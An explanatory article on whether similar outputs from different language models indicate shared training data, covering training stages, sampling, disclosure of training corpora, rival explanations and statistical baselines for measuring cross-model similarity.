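# Whether similar answers from different language models reveal shared training data

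## How language models are trained and what "independently trained" means

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and a few dozen other developers each build their own models with their own staff and computers, but the models often give very similar answers to the same request. This may be because they learned from the same text, or because each is capable enough to find the answer that the problem dictates. The reason matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, because agreement between two models that learned from the same web page is weak evidence that their answer is correct.

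When several language models are asked to write a Python function that reverses a list, most will return a line such as `return items[::-1]` or a short loop. When asked to name a tree, most will say oak. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put this request to 105 models, and oak made up 95% of the answers. The task explains the agreement on the function, because Python offers only a few short ways to reverse a list, and a programmer who had never seen anyone else's solution would soon find one of them. Nothing in the request for a tree favours oak over maple or pine. Oak is an arbitrary choice, a feature of an answer that could have been different without making the answer worse. The function contains arbitrary choices too, such as the name `items`, so a single piece of code can mix agreement that the task explains with agreement that it does not.

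### From raw text to an assistant

Developers train a model in stages, of which pretraining is the first and largest. The developer gathers a huge corpus and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the corpus, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole corpus. This objective rewards matching the corpus, so it favours true sentences and working programs only to the extent that they are common there. Habits that recur across the corpus, including ones that serve no purpose, become probable in the model's output.

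Training corpora have grown. According to *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on an open training corpus, GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, while recent publicly documented models such as DeepSeek v3 and Llama 4 used between 14 and 36 trillion. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, give the size of the text only as more than 10 trillion tokens, the top bracket on the form required by European law.

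Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce five more, as if continuing a list on a web page. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on example requests paired with good answers, still by next-token prediction. In preference tuning, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Some developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen behaviour that scores highly. Others train the model directly on the compared pairs, which is called direct preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning also works without human judgement where a computer can check the result. For example, the model can earn a reward for writing a program that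 passes a set of tests. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data for its Gemini 3 Pro family.

Post-training can make models similar even if they were pretrained on different text. Rewards for passing tests can push two models towards the same working program, and developers who tune for similar tastes may end up with similar assistants.

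Post-training also narrows the range of answers a model gives. Parikh measured this on OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developer publishes a copy of the model after each training stage. At each stage, Parikh sampled 20 answers to each of 96 requests such as "name a tree". The average entropy of the answers, a measure of their spread, was 3.19 bits for the base model, equivalent to about nine equally likely words. It fell to 1.35 bits after supervised fine-tuning, equivalent to about two and a half words, and to 1.09 bits after the later stages. Part of the first drop came from the model learning to reply with an answer at all, because the base model had to respond by continuing raw text.

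### An answer is one draw from a distribution

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its answers still vary. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favors the more probable tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if a model gives oak 60%, maple 30% and pine 10%, those figures stay the same at temperature 1 but become about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

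A single answer is therefore weak evidence about a model, and two quantities need to be measured. Within-model similarity is how alike one model's repeated answers to the same prompt are. Cross-model similarity is how alike different models' answers are; "low cross-model variance" in a paper means that this similarity is high. For one-word answers, if one model gives answer i with probability p(i) and another gives it with probability q(i), two draws from the first model match with probability Σp(i)², and one draw from each model matches with probability Σp(i)q(i).

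Two answers sampled from the 60/30/10 model have a 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 46%, chance of matching. A second model with the same probabilities would therefore agree with it only 46% of the time. With greedy decoding, the two would agree every time, even though neither model has changed. Cross-model similarity is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature and the within-model similarity.

Within-model similarity can also be perfect when cross-model similarity is zero. This would happen if one model always said oak and another always said maple. Something close to it occurs in practice. When Parikh asked models to name a cheese, Claude Fable 5 said gouda eight times out of eight, while other models favoured cheddar.

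Models that share pretraining data can still give different answers. DeepSeek built v3-0324 and v3.2 from the same pretrained base, yet v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. Their most frequent answers differed in 40 categories. The gap between the two models shrank under greedy decoding, so much of it came from how widely v3.2 spread its answers.

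Researchers outside the companies cannot always control the sampling. When Parikh requested temperature zero, the answers from 47 of the 105 models did not become less varied. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. The only way to find out how similar one of these models' answers are to each other is to ask it the same question many times.

### Which sources developers share, and how little they disclose

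The best-documented shared source is Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages collected automatically. GPT-3 set the pattern of combining it with other digitised material such as books, and *Common Corpus* reports that nearly all later language models share this pipeline. Drawing on developers' own papers, *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi as model families trained on parts of Common Crawl, and GPT, Llama and PaLM as also trained on Wikipedia and books.

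Current documents confirm the outline but give few details. OpenAI names only one dataset for GPT-6 Astra, Common Crawl, and mentions source code and reference works in general terms. Anthropic names Common Crawl and adds "specialized datasets" from GitHub, where programmers publish code, and from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. Google names no dataset. Question-and-answer sites for programmers, such as Stack Overflow, are an obvious candidate for a common source of code because a broad crawl of the public web can include them, but none of the three companies names one.

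Developers publish these documents because the European Union's AI Act requires a summary of the training content for general-purpose models. The official template requires them to identify a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used for that type of content, according to the Spanish government's open-data portal (datos.gob.es, 2025). A developer that took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets could therefore leave out a dataset of 300 billion tokens, which is as much text as GPT-3 was trained on.

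Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker kept by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, counts 80 published summaries and lists 46 more models that appear to need one but have none. It grades GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 C and D+, and DeepSeek-V4 D+ on both. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published in August, criticizes most developers for naming Common Crawl without the version. That omission is serious because Common Crawl releases new collections at intervals, so two companies that both use it may hold quite different pages. As of August, no developer had listed the particular websites it crawled.

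*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their practices and found that training data was among the topics the companies disclosed least about. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the Index had changed many of its questions and some of its companies. However, some companies had also withdrawn information they once published.

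In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) counted four developers out of 30 that had opened their training data as of September 2024. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) has since linked to the datasets used to train Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, including the web corpus FineWeb-2 and the mathematical corpus FineMath. Such lists need careful reading because two corpora with different names can contain the same pages. FineWeb-2, for example, is a filtered selection from Common Crawl. For the leading commercial models, nobody outside the companies can calculate data overlap, the share of training text that two models have in common as identical or near-identical documents.

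### Training text that models wrote

New models are now trained partly on the outputs of older ones. Synthetic data is training text written by a model. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In classic distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible answer. With language models, the developer often trains the student on text the teacher wrote, so the two terms overlap heavily. DeepSeek used distillation for v3-0324, one of the releases mentioned above, training its chat model on the outputs of a sibling model built for step-by-step reasoning.

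Developers commonly train language models on synthetic data generated by other models. OpenAI reports that the synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra came from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised "internal and third-party models" that it does not name. Google used its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic refers to large language models but does not name any that are on the market. Inflection AI, a smaller company, reports datasets made from "synthetic distilled data" in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) but does not name the teacher model.

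Model-written text can also enter training data without the developer seeking it out, because people post chatbot answers online and crawlers collect them. Anthropic dates the crawling for Claude Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026, when chatbots were already widely used, so its crawler very probably fetched some pages written by other companies' models.

### What "independently trained" usually means

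Researchers commonly call models independently trained when different organisations produced them, or when they come from separate training runs with different network designs and procedures. The phrase seldom means that the models learned from separate data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 44 vision and language models, including members of the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families, without claiming that they shared no training data. This usage suits a study of how models represent the world. It misleads only if a reader takes "independent" in the statistical sense, in which one model's answer would give no information about another's.

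Successive releases from one company often fail even the looser standard. Grok 4.6 is a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, according to SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), and Google based every later model in the Gemini 3 Pro family on Gemini 3 Pro. A survey that counts such models as separate will find agreement that comes partly from their shared base. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of any earlier model, but its training data included text from three earlier GPT models.

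"Shared data" is just as loose a phrase, and people use it for at least three situations.

Two models have data overlap when they trained on some of the same documents. Li and colleagues formalize this simply in their experiments by making a chosen proportion of the items in two training sets identical and the rest unique to each. Overlap can give both models the peculiarities of a single page, such as a wrong solution to a textbook exercise or an odd variable name.

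Two models may instead have trained on different samples of the same kind of text. If all the English pages on the web were split at random between two companies, the companies would have no page in common, apart from copies. Yet oaks would appear about equally often in both sets, and programmers in both would call a loop counter `i`. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on disjoint sets of images, such as faces, still developed similar internal representations. Because that result concerns images and internal representations, it is only suggestive for written answers. If the same holds for text, deleting every document that two corpora share would leave much of the models' similarity in place.

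Two models may also have learned from text written by the same third model, called the teacher. Two companies could put different questions to the teacher and end up with no documents in common. A check for duplicates would then find nothing, but both training sets would still contain the words and layouts that the teacher uses most. If both trained models answered "oak" to the same question, the cause might be a preference that the teacher acquired in its own post-training.

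## The argument from similar answers to shared training data

People who see several language models produce nearly the same program often conclude that the models learned it from the same place. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Different models' answers to programming requests vary little.
2. Data overlap makes models' answers vary less.
3. The programming text in different models' training sets overlaps heavily.
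4. So the answers vary little because the training text overlaps.

The first three steps are claims of fact, and each is roughly right within limits that matter. The fourth does not follow from them.

### How alike the programs are

Models write similar code for short, well-defined problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 contest-style problems and compared the programs with CodeBLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that combines matches in words, syntax and the flow of data between variables. In C++, programs from different models scored 0.55 on average and programs from the same model 0.76. The 0.55 average is hard to interpret on its own because any two C++ programs share some syntax. It may also understate the similarity on everyday requests, because the researchers dropped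 342 problems as too easy, and they note that models tend to solve such problems correctly and with similar structure.

Different models' answers are less alike on larger, looser tasks. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) asked twenty models for 250 kinds of server program, such as a service that shortens web addresses and stores them in a database. They then compared the programs written by GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a Gemini model. Similarity in word sequences averaged 0.04 between programs from different models and 0.25 between programs from the same model. For data flow, the scores were 0.19 and 0.40. A classifier trained on the programs identified which of the twenty models had written a program 88.5% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

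A classifier can tell two models' programs apart by small but consistent differences, so high accuracy does not show that the programs differ much. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Token Signatures of Code*. They collected 1,000 programs per run from each of ten models for each of 22 machine-learning tasks, counted the tokens, and trained a decision tree to tell two models apart. They then removed the most informative token and retrained the tree. If accuracy drops to 50% once `print` is removed, the programs differed only in their use of `print`, whereas if it stays high, the differences are spread across many tokens.

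The choice of measure can also make answers look more similar than they are. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes an entry to a competition on detecting machine-written code. Chauhan and Nur plotted programs from ten model families using CodeBERT, a model that turns code into lists of numbers. The families overlapped almost completely, but human programs overlapped with them too. Chauhan and Nur conclude that CodeBERT's numbers are too coarse to tell authors apart, which is more likely than humans and models all writing the same code.

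So low variance is a fair description of short problems with a checkable answer. It is a poor description of open-ended programming.

### What overlap does, and how much of it there is

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) gave the name "component-sharing hypothesis" to the idea that organisations produce more uniform outcomes when they build their decision systems from the same training data or the same models. On benchmarks for algorithmic fairness, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform. Li and colleagues found that overlap in training data also makes the internal representations of small image and text models more alike, as does giving two models more similar tasks. Neither result concerns the written answers of large language models. The direction of the effect is well supported, but these experiments don't show how large it is for code.

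For open models, the overlap in programming text is easy to document. The builders of The Stack, a public collection of code, downloaded 51.76 billion files from 137 million GitHub repositories, according to *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024). The Moxin model trained on part of The Stack, and the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the StarCoder models used a cleaned version of it. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a corpus taken directly from GitHub that kept only projects under three families of permissive licence and applied filters much like those of The Stack. The training data for StarCoder 2 also included Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024).

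Programmers copy each other's files, which adds overlap between training sets that no list of sources would show. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 70% of the files on GitHub are clones. Two model developers could therefore choose entirely different repositories and still collect much of the same code. Most developers remove duplicates, and doing so cut about 40% of the permissively licensed files collected for The Stack. But each developer removes duplicates only within its own corpus, so two developers who both collected copies of a file will each still have one.

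Two training datasets may keep slightly different versions of the same file. Chopra ran The Stack's deduplication script on the full history of hundreds of repositories. The script keeps whichever version it reads first. With the versions in arbitrary order, it kept the current one for only about half of the files. Two such versions would be nearly identical, so they count as overlap, but a search for exact copies would miss them.

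The training corpora of the leading commercial models are not public, so how much code they share can only be inferred. The overlap is probably substantial for popular public projects, which any broad crawl of GitHub would include. It is much harder to guess for licensed code, private code and code written by models.

### The missing premise

Even if all three factual claims are true, shared training data may not explain the similar answers. Suppose two pupils who own the same textbook both write that seven times eight is 56. They share a source, the source contains the answer, and reading the same book makes pupils more alike in general. But they would still have written 56 if they had owned different books.

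The argument also needs the premise that the answers would vary more if the models' training data did not overlap. This premise concerns a situation that never happened, and neither the similarity of the answers nor the contents of the training sets is enough on its own to establish it.

Discussions of the subject often merge the question of whether models share training data with the question of whether that sharing causes their similar answers. Inspecting the corpora could settle the first question. Answering the second requires knowing or estimating what the answers would look like without the shared data. Even when corpora are known to overlap, the overlap may not be the cause. Two corpora might also have almost nothing in common except one web page with a mistake in it, and that page could fully explain why two models make the same mistake.

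Nobody can retrain a commercial model without the shared files, so researchers compare the observed similarity with a baseline, the similarity they would expect if the cause under test were absent. The result depends heavily on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) discusses a simple one that assumes two models are right or wrong independently of each other. Models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would then both be right or both be wrong with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is 52% for two models with 60% accuracy and 82% for two with 90% accuracy. The more accurate pair would agree more often whatever data the models were trained on. Some questions are also hard for every model, which raises agreement further, so researchers must choose whether the baseline should account for difficulty. The paper concludes that there is no neutral standard for deciding when models agree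 too much.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how close in meaning different models' answers were to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. It compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas and found that 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, its threshold for convergence. The original same-request pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. The objection also applies to code, because two programs that solve the same problem will share vocabulary from the problem statement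 even if their authors have read nothing in common.

### Rival explanations

Four other explanations compete with data overlap, and several of them may be true together.

Models may give similar answers because the task permits few good ones. This is the natural first guess for programming, where a wrong program fails visibly, although the number of good answers varies widely between tasks. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs resembled other models' programs less than weaker models' programs did. If greater ability led models to the same best solution, the strongest models should have been the most alike. The researchers suggest that stronger models handle unusual cases more precisely, which leads to less common code, while weaker models fall back on generic patterns.

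Models may give similar answers because their post-training is similar, and Parikh's census of one-word answers partly supports this explanation. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of answers that matched the modal answer, the most common one across all the models, from 23% to 54%. But most of the preference was already present in the base models. When Parikh compared the probabilities of about six leading answers in each category, the base models ranked the modal answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. According to Parikh, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), which tracked similarity through the training stages of two open model families, also argues that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies convergence instead of introducing it. There are exceptions. When asked to pick any word, the OLMo base model never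 gave "serendipity" in 199 tries, but after fine-tuning it was the most common answer, with 27 out of 198.

Models may have learned from each other's outputs. In the forum thread *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, the poster asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a funny joke, and all three told the one about scientists who don't trust atoms. The poster guessed that someone had published a chat containing that joke and that later models learned it as the expected reply, but nobody in the thread tested this. A commenter thought human raters' ordinary taste could explain the joke, and also pointed to distillation and to the datasets that developers publish and reuse. The poster then asked each model for five more jokes, and only one of those appeared twice.

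Finally, the models may have similar architectures and training objectives. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network, trained to predict the next token. This factor is the hardest of the four to assess on its own. A network's design contains no information about trees or sorting algorithms, so it cannot supply the content of an answer, but it could lead two models to learn the same patterns from different text.

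Researchers have mostly discussed the cause in passing. Chauhan and Nur suggest three reasons why machine-written code looks similar: overlapping corpora such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, similar architectures and ways of generating text, and the small number of valid approaches to contest problems. They ran no experiment to separate these hypotheses. The plot that prompted their discussion is also weak evidence of a similarity, because the human code overlapped with the machine-written code.

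Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear but suggest shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic data. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, found that models' incorrect programs tend to fail the same tests, while people's fail in more varied ways. They attribute the models' shared failures to biases in the training data and a limited ability to transfer reasoning. Tihanyi and colleagues expect overlapping corpora to give models a broad mixture of styles, but mention the concern that training on machine-written code will make those styles converge.

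It is more plausible that similar answers have several causes than just one. Capable models should give the same answer to questions that have a correct one, and models trained on other models' text should also pick up habits unrelated to correctness. Asking models to toss a fair coin separates these two causes. If several models nearly always reply "heads", capability can't explain the agreement, because a perfectly capable model would reply "tails" half the time.

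### How the causes connect

Two developers draw their training sets from the same pool of text that web crawlers can reach. Their models may give similar answers because both trained on the same page and reproduce its patterns. They may also give similar answers because both learned enough to solve the problem and it has few good solutions, whether or not they learned from the same pages. Post-training and text from a common teacher model are later sources of similarity.

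More data strengthens both of the first two paths. If two developers each take a random fraction f of the pool, a page in one corpus has a chance f of being in the other. They therefore share a tenth of their pages if each takes a tenth of the pool, and four fifths if each takes four fifths. Larger training sets also tend to produce more capable models. Comparing small old models with large new ones would therefore show overlap and similarity rising together, even if overlap had no effect on similarity. The amount of data is a confounder, a common cause of both.

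Comparing only models of equal ability helps, but it can also hide part of the effect of shared training data, because shared documents may themselves create ability. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) examined MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The StarCoderBase models did better on problems whose solutions had appeared in their training data than on other problems, and the problems they had seen do not seem to have been easier. If two models both solve a problem because both trained on its solution, the shared data has made their answers similar by making both models more capable, and a comparison that holds capability fixed will miss this. But two other model families in the same study, Pythia and CodeGen-NL, generally did worse on the problems they had seen. The paper attributes the similarity between those two families'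 results to their having trained on the same data, which is the inference in question here.

### How far a similar answer should move an opinion

Bayes' rule shows why some similarities are much better evidence of shared data than others. It multiplies the initial odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

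Suppose two models have a 0.9 probability of giving similar answers to a programming task if they share training data, and a 0.8 probability if they do not, because the task would make most answers alike anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so similar answers are very weak evidence of shared data. Someone who was 50% sure that the models share data should move to about 53%, and someone who was 95% sure should move to about 95.5%.

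Now suppose both programs contain the same peculiar detail, such as a misspelled variable name. The probability of this might be 0.3 if the models share data, since most shared oddities never appear in the output, and 0.01 if they do not. The ratio is 30, which raises the probability of shared data from 50% to 97%. The detail is less likely than low variance under either hypothesis, but it is better evidence because the ratio between its two probabilities is larger.

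The 0.01 is the weak point because it has to cover every way the detail could appear in both models without overlap, including a common teacher. If a popular teacher model tends to misspell the name that way, the probability without overlap might be 0.1, and then a starting probability of 50% rises only to 75%. One also can't simply multiply the ratios for several shared oddities, because the oddities may all come from one page.

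The same numbers can be used to address the causal question if they describe the effect of removing the overlap and changing nothing else. In the first example, removing it would lower the chance of low variance from 0.9 to 0.8. If overlap never makes answers less alike, then among cases where models share data and answer alike, (0.9 − 0.8)/0.9, or about one in nine, would not have had similar answers without the overlap. Being certain that the models share data would not change that fraction.

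### What each explanation predicts

The explanations all fit the similar answers that people have already noticed, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the problem, the models or the training changes.

| Main cause of the similarity | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Data overlap | Answers are most alike on problems that many web pages cover, and less alike on problems written after training. Models share arbitrary details that appear in particular documents. Training on separate documents makes answers vary more. |
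| Few good answers | Answers stay alike on new problems that the models can solve. Agreement is strong on whatever affects correctness and weak on arbitrary choices. A looser task brings more variety. |
| Similar post-training | Base models differ more than the assistants made from them. Similarity jumps at a particular training stage. |
| Learning from other models' outputs | Similarity is strongest among models with a common teacher. The details they share match the teacher's habits more closely than they match human writing. |
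| Similar architecture and objective | Models of one design stay alike when they train on different text. Changing the design while keeping the text makes answers vary more. |

Some of these tests give ambiguous results. Answers may vary more on new problems only because those problems are harder and models fail at them in different ways. Answers that differ from the most common one are also hard to interpret. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) tested fifteen models on well-known algorithms and found that some correct programs differed from the most common solution. The paper takes this as a sign that those models retrieved the algorithm independently and did not converge on one stored response. This is evidence against a single common source for those programs, but a model could also have memorised a less popular version from a different page.

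## Measuring similarity against a fair baseline

Each explanation in the table predicts that answers will become more or less alike under some condition. Testing these predictions requires a measure of similarity and a suitable baseline. If two models agree on 80% of questions, that may be far more than we would expect from their abilities alone, or slightly less.

### How accuracy alone produces agreement

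Suppose two models take a test with four options per question, and their errors are independent and evenly spread. Independent means that one model's being wrong on a question does not change the chance that the other is wrong. Evenly spread means that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, both models pick the right option with probability p₁p₂ and both err with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). When both err, they pick the same wrong option a third of the time. The chance that they give the same answer is therefore

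p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/3

Two models that are each 60% accurate agree on 0.36 + 0.16/3, or 41%, of the questions. Two that are each 90% accurate agree on 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 81%. Accuracy alone nearly doubles the agreement. (The earlier figures of 52% and 82% were higher because they counted two different wrong answers as agreement.)

A common correction is to compute (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), as in the statistic Cohen's kappa. This gives 0 for agreement at the expected level and 1 for perfect agreement. If both pairs of models agreed on 85% of the questions, the less accurate pair would score 0.74 and the more accurate pair only 0.20.

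Real tests rarely meet the two assumptions. If each question has one tempting wrong option that models choose whenever they are wrong, the two models with 60% accuracy agree on 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%, of the questions. Uneven difficulty also raises agreement. Two models that are each right on 90% of the easy half of a test and 30% of the hard half have 60% accuracy overall, but they agree on about 53% of the questions even if their errors are independent within each half. Someone using the simple formula would compare 53% with an expected 41% and might suspect shared training data.

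Adjusting the baseline for tempting options carries the opposite risk of removing the effect being studied. Both models may favor a wrong option because they learned the same misconception from the same pages. This is one reason researchers look separately at agreement on wrong answers.

### Splitting the variation among prompts, models and sampling

Open-ended requests have no correct option to count. Researchers can instead score each answer, for example for originality, and ask how much of the variation in scores comes from the choice of model. They write the score of model m's answer to prompt p on run r as a sum:

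Y(m,p,r) = μ + α(m) + β(p) + γ(m,p) + ε(m,p,r)

Here μ is the overall average, α(m) is how far the model's scores tend to lie above or below it, and β(p) is the same for the prompt. The term γ(m,p) covers prompts that suit some models better than others, and ε(m,p,r) is what still varies when the same model answers the same prompt again. If the terms are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = σ²(model) + σ²(prompt) + σ²(model × prompt) + σ²(sampling)

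Dividing each part of the variance by the total gives its share. When the share due to the model is small, cross-model variance is literally low, because knowing which model wrote an answer would do little to help predict its score.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) applied this split to 12 models and 10 prompts, with 100 samples of each combination. Every prompt asked for uses of a plastic bottle, and the prompts differed only in wording. For example, one assigned the model a creative persona and another contained typing errors. An automated scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each answer. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in originality, wording for 36%, and repeated sampling for 11%. For the number of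 ideas, the shares were 51%, 4% and 34%, respectively.

The models in this experiment therefore differed a good deal, at least in their scores, but some of the difference may have little to do with ideas. Haase and colleagues left each provider's default settings in place, so the model share includes differences in temperature. The scorer also tended to rate longer ideas as more original.

A small model share would not have identified a cause either. Suppose the model, prompt and sampling variances are each 1, with no interaction, so that the model share is a third. If more varied prompts raise the prompt variance to 8, the model share falls to a tenth, although the models differ as much as before. The originality score also discards most of the content, so two models could get the same score with entirely different ideas. When the answers really are alike, the model share is small whether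 the models learned from the same pages, went through similar post-training or found the only good answers.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies read 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and financial analysts, and rate each one on 13 measures. The differences between transcripts that the models agreed on made up 74% of the variance in ratings for sentiment, but 13% for integrity. Any overlap in the models' training data was the same for both measures, so the share of variance does not measure that overlap.

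The models agreed least on the measure with the clearest rule, which was to count specific items such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the length of the text. Each transcript has more or less one correct result, but models agree on it only if they can work it out, and here they shared only 4% of the variance. The researchers had chosen cheap models, and newer ones disagreed less across the measures but still disagreed.

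### Comparing texts as vectors

To compare the content of two answers directly, researchers commonly use an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

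The cosine of two vectors is found by multiplying them number by number, adding up the results, and dividing the sum by the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

An embedding reflects a text's topic, language, length and tone as well as the point it makes, so two answers to the same request have a fairly high cosine similarity even when they make different points. The cosine is therefore not a percentage of shared ideas.

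### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues used this measure in *Artificial Hivemind*, published in October 2025. They selected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto for a self-help page. They gave these to more than 70 models and reported results for 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1, with the least probable tokens excluded.

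In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, the study's threshold for strong repetition. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Some answers shared exact wording. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

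A side result in the paper by Jiang and colleagues helps test whether models agree because a task permits few good answers. People judged how many reasonable answers each request allowed. Across 42 models, average similarity was 0.800 for requests that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest. The difference would probably be larger if the number of good answers were the main influence on similarity. But the grouping was crude, because people disagreed widely about the same request, sometimes with answers ranging from "fewer than 3" to "more than 20".

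Jiang and colleagues list shared data pipelines, synthetic data, post-training, memorisation and generalisation as possible causes. They leave it to future research to distinguish among these, and propose testing base models to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

### A stricter comparison

Schaeffer and colleagues objected that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, and measured their median similarity at 0.11. Their own baseline used only pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

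The researchers identified different ideas in two ways, using the original answers from 43 of the models. For 50 requests, an algorithm grouped the answers by their vectors, and the researchers paired answers from different groups. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. Because this method uses the same vectors to sort and compare the answers, the researchers also had Claude Fable 5 read answers to 15 requests and label the main idea of each. Pairs with different labels had a median of 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8. Two answers can therefore score 0.8 even when their ideas differ.

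The excess similarity that remained after this comparison is based on the original paper's finding that 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which is 1.9 times the first of these rates and 3.1 times the second. However, the 61% comes from the paper's test of repeated answers from a single model, under a sampling method meant to increase variety, so it is evidence of excess similarity within a model. For different models, the closest comparison is between the original averages of 0.71 to 0.82 and the new medians of 0.70 to 0.72, which leaves an excess of between almost nothing and about 0.1.

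The stricter baseline is too low in one respect, because it excludes every pair that shares an idea. Independent writers sometimes have the same idea, so any realistic group of writers would exceed it. It may also be too high, because it consists of answers written by models. If models share a style because of their training, that style raises the baseline too and hides part of the effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the original paper's best-known example, in which answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% anything to do with weaving. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 81% mentioned a river. The answers concentrate heavily on one idea, with many rare alternatives. But "time is a river" is a very old human metaphor, and nobody can say whether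 81% is excessive without knowing how often people would choose it.

The same problem affects another of the original measurements. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 from 25 models and found that they came from about eight models on average. They would all come from one model if each model wrote in its own distinct way, and from about 22 if the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them. Eight lies between the two, but there is no figure for 25 independent writers to compare it with.

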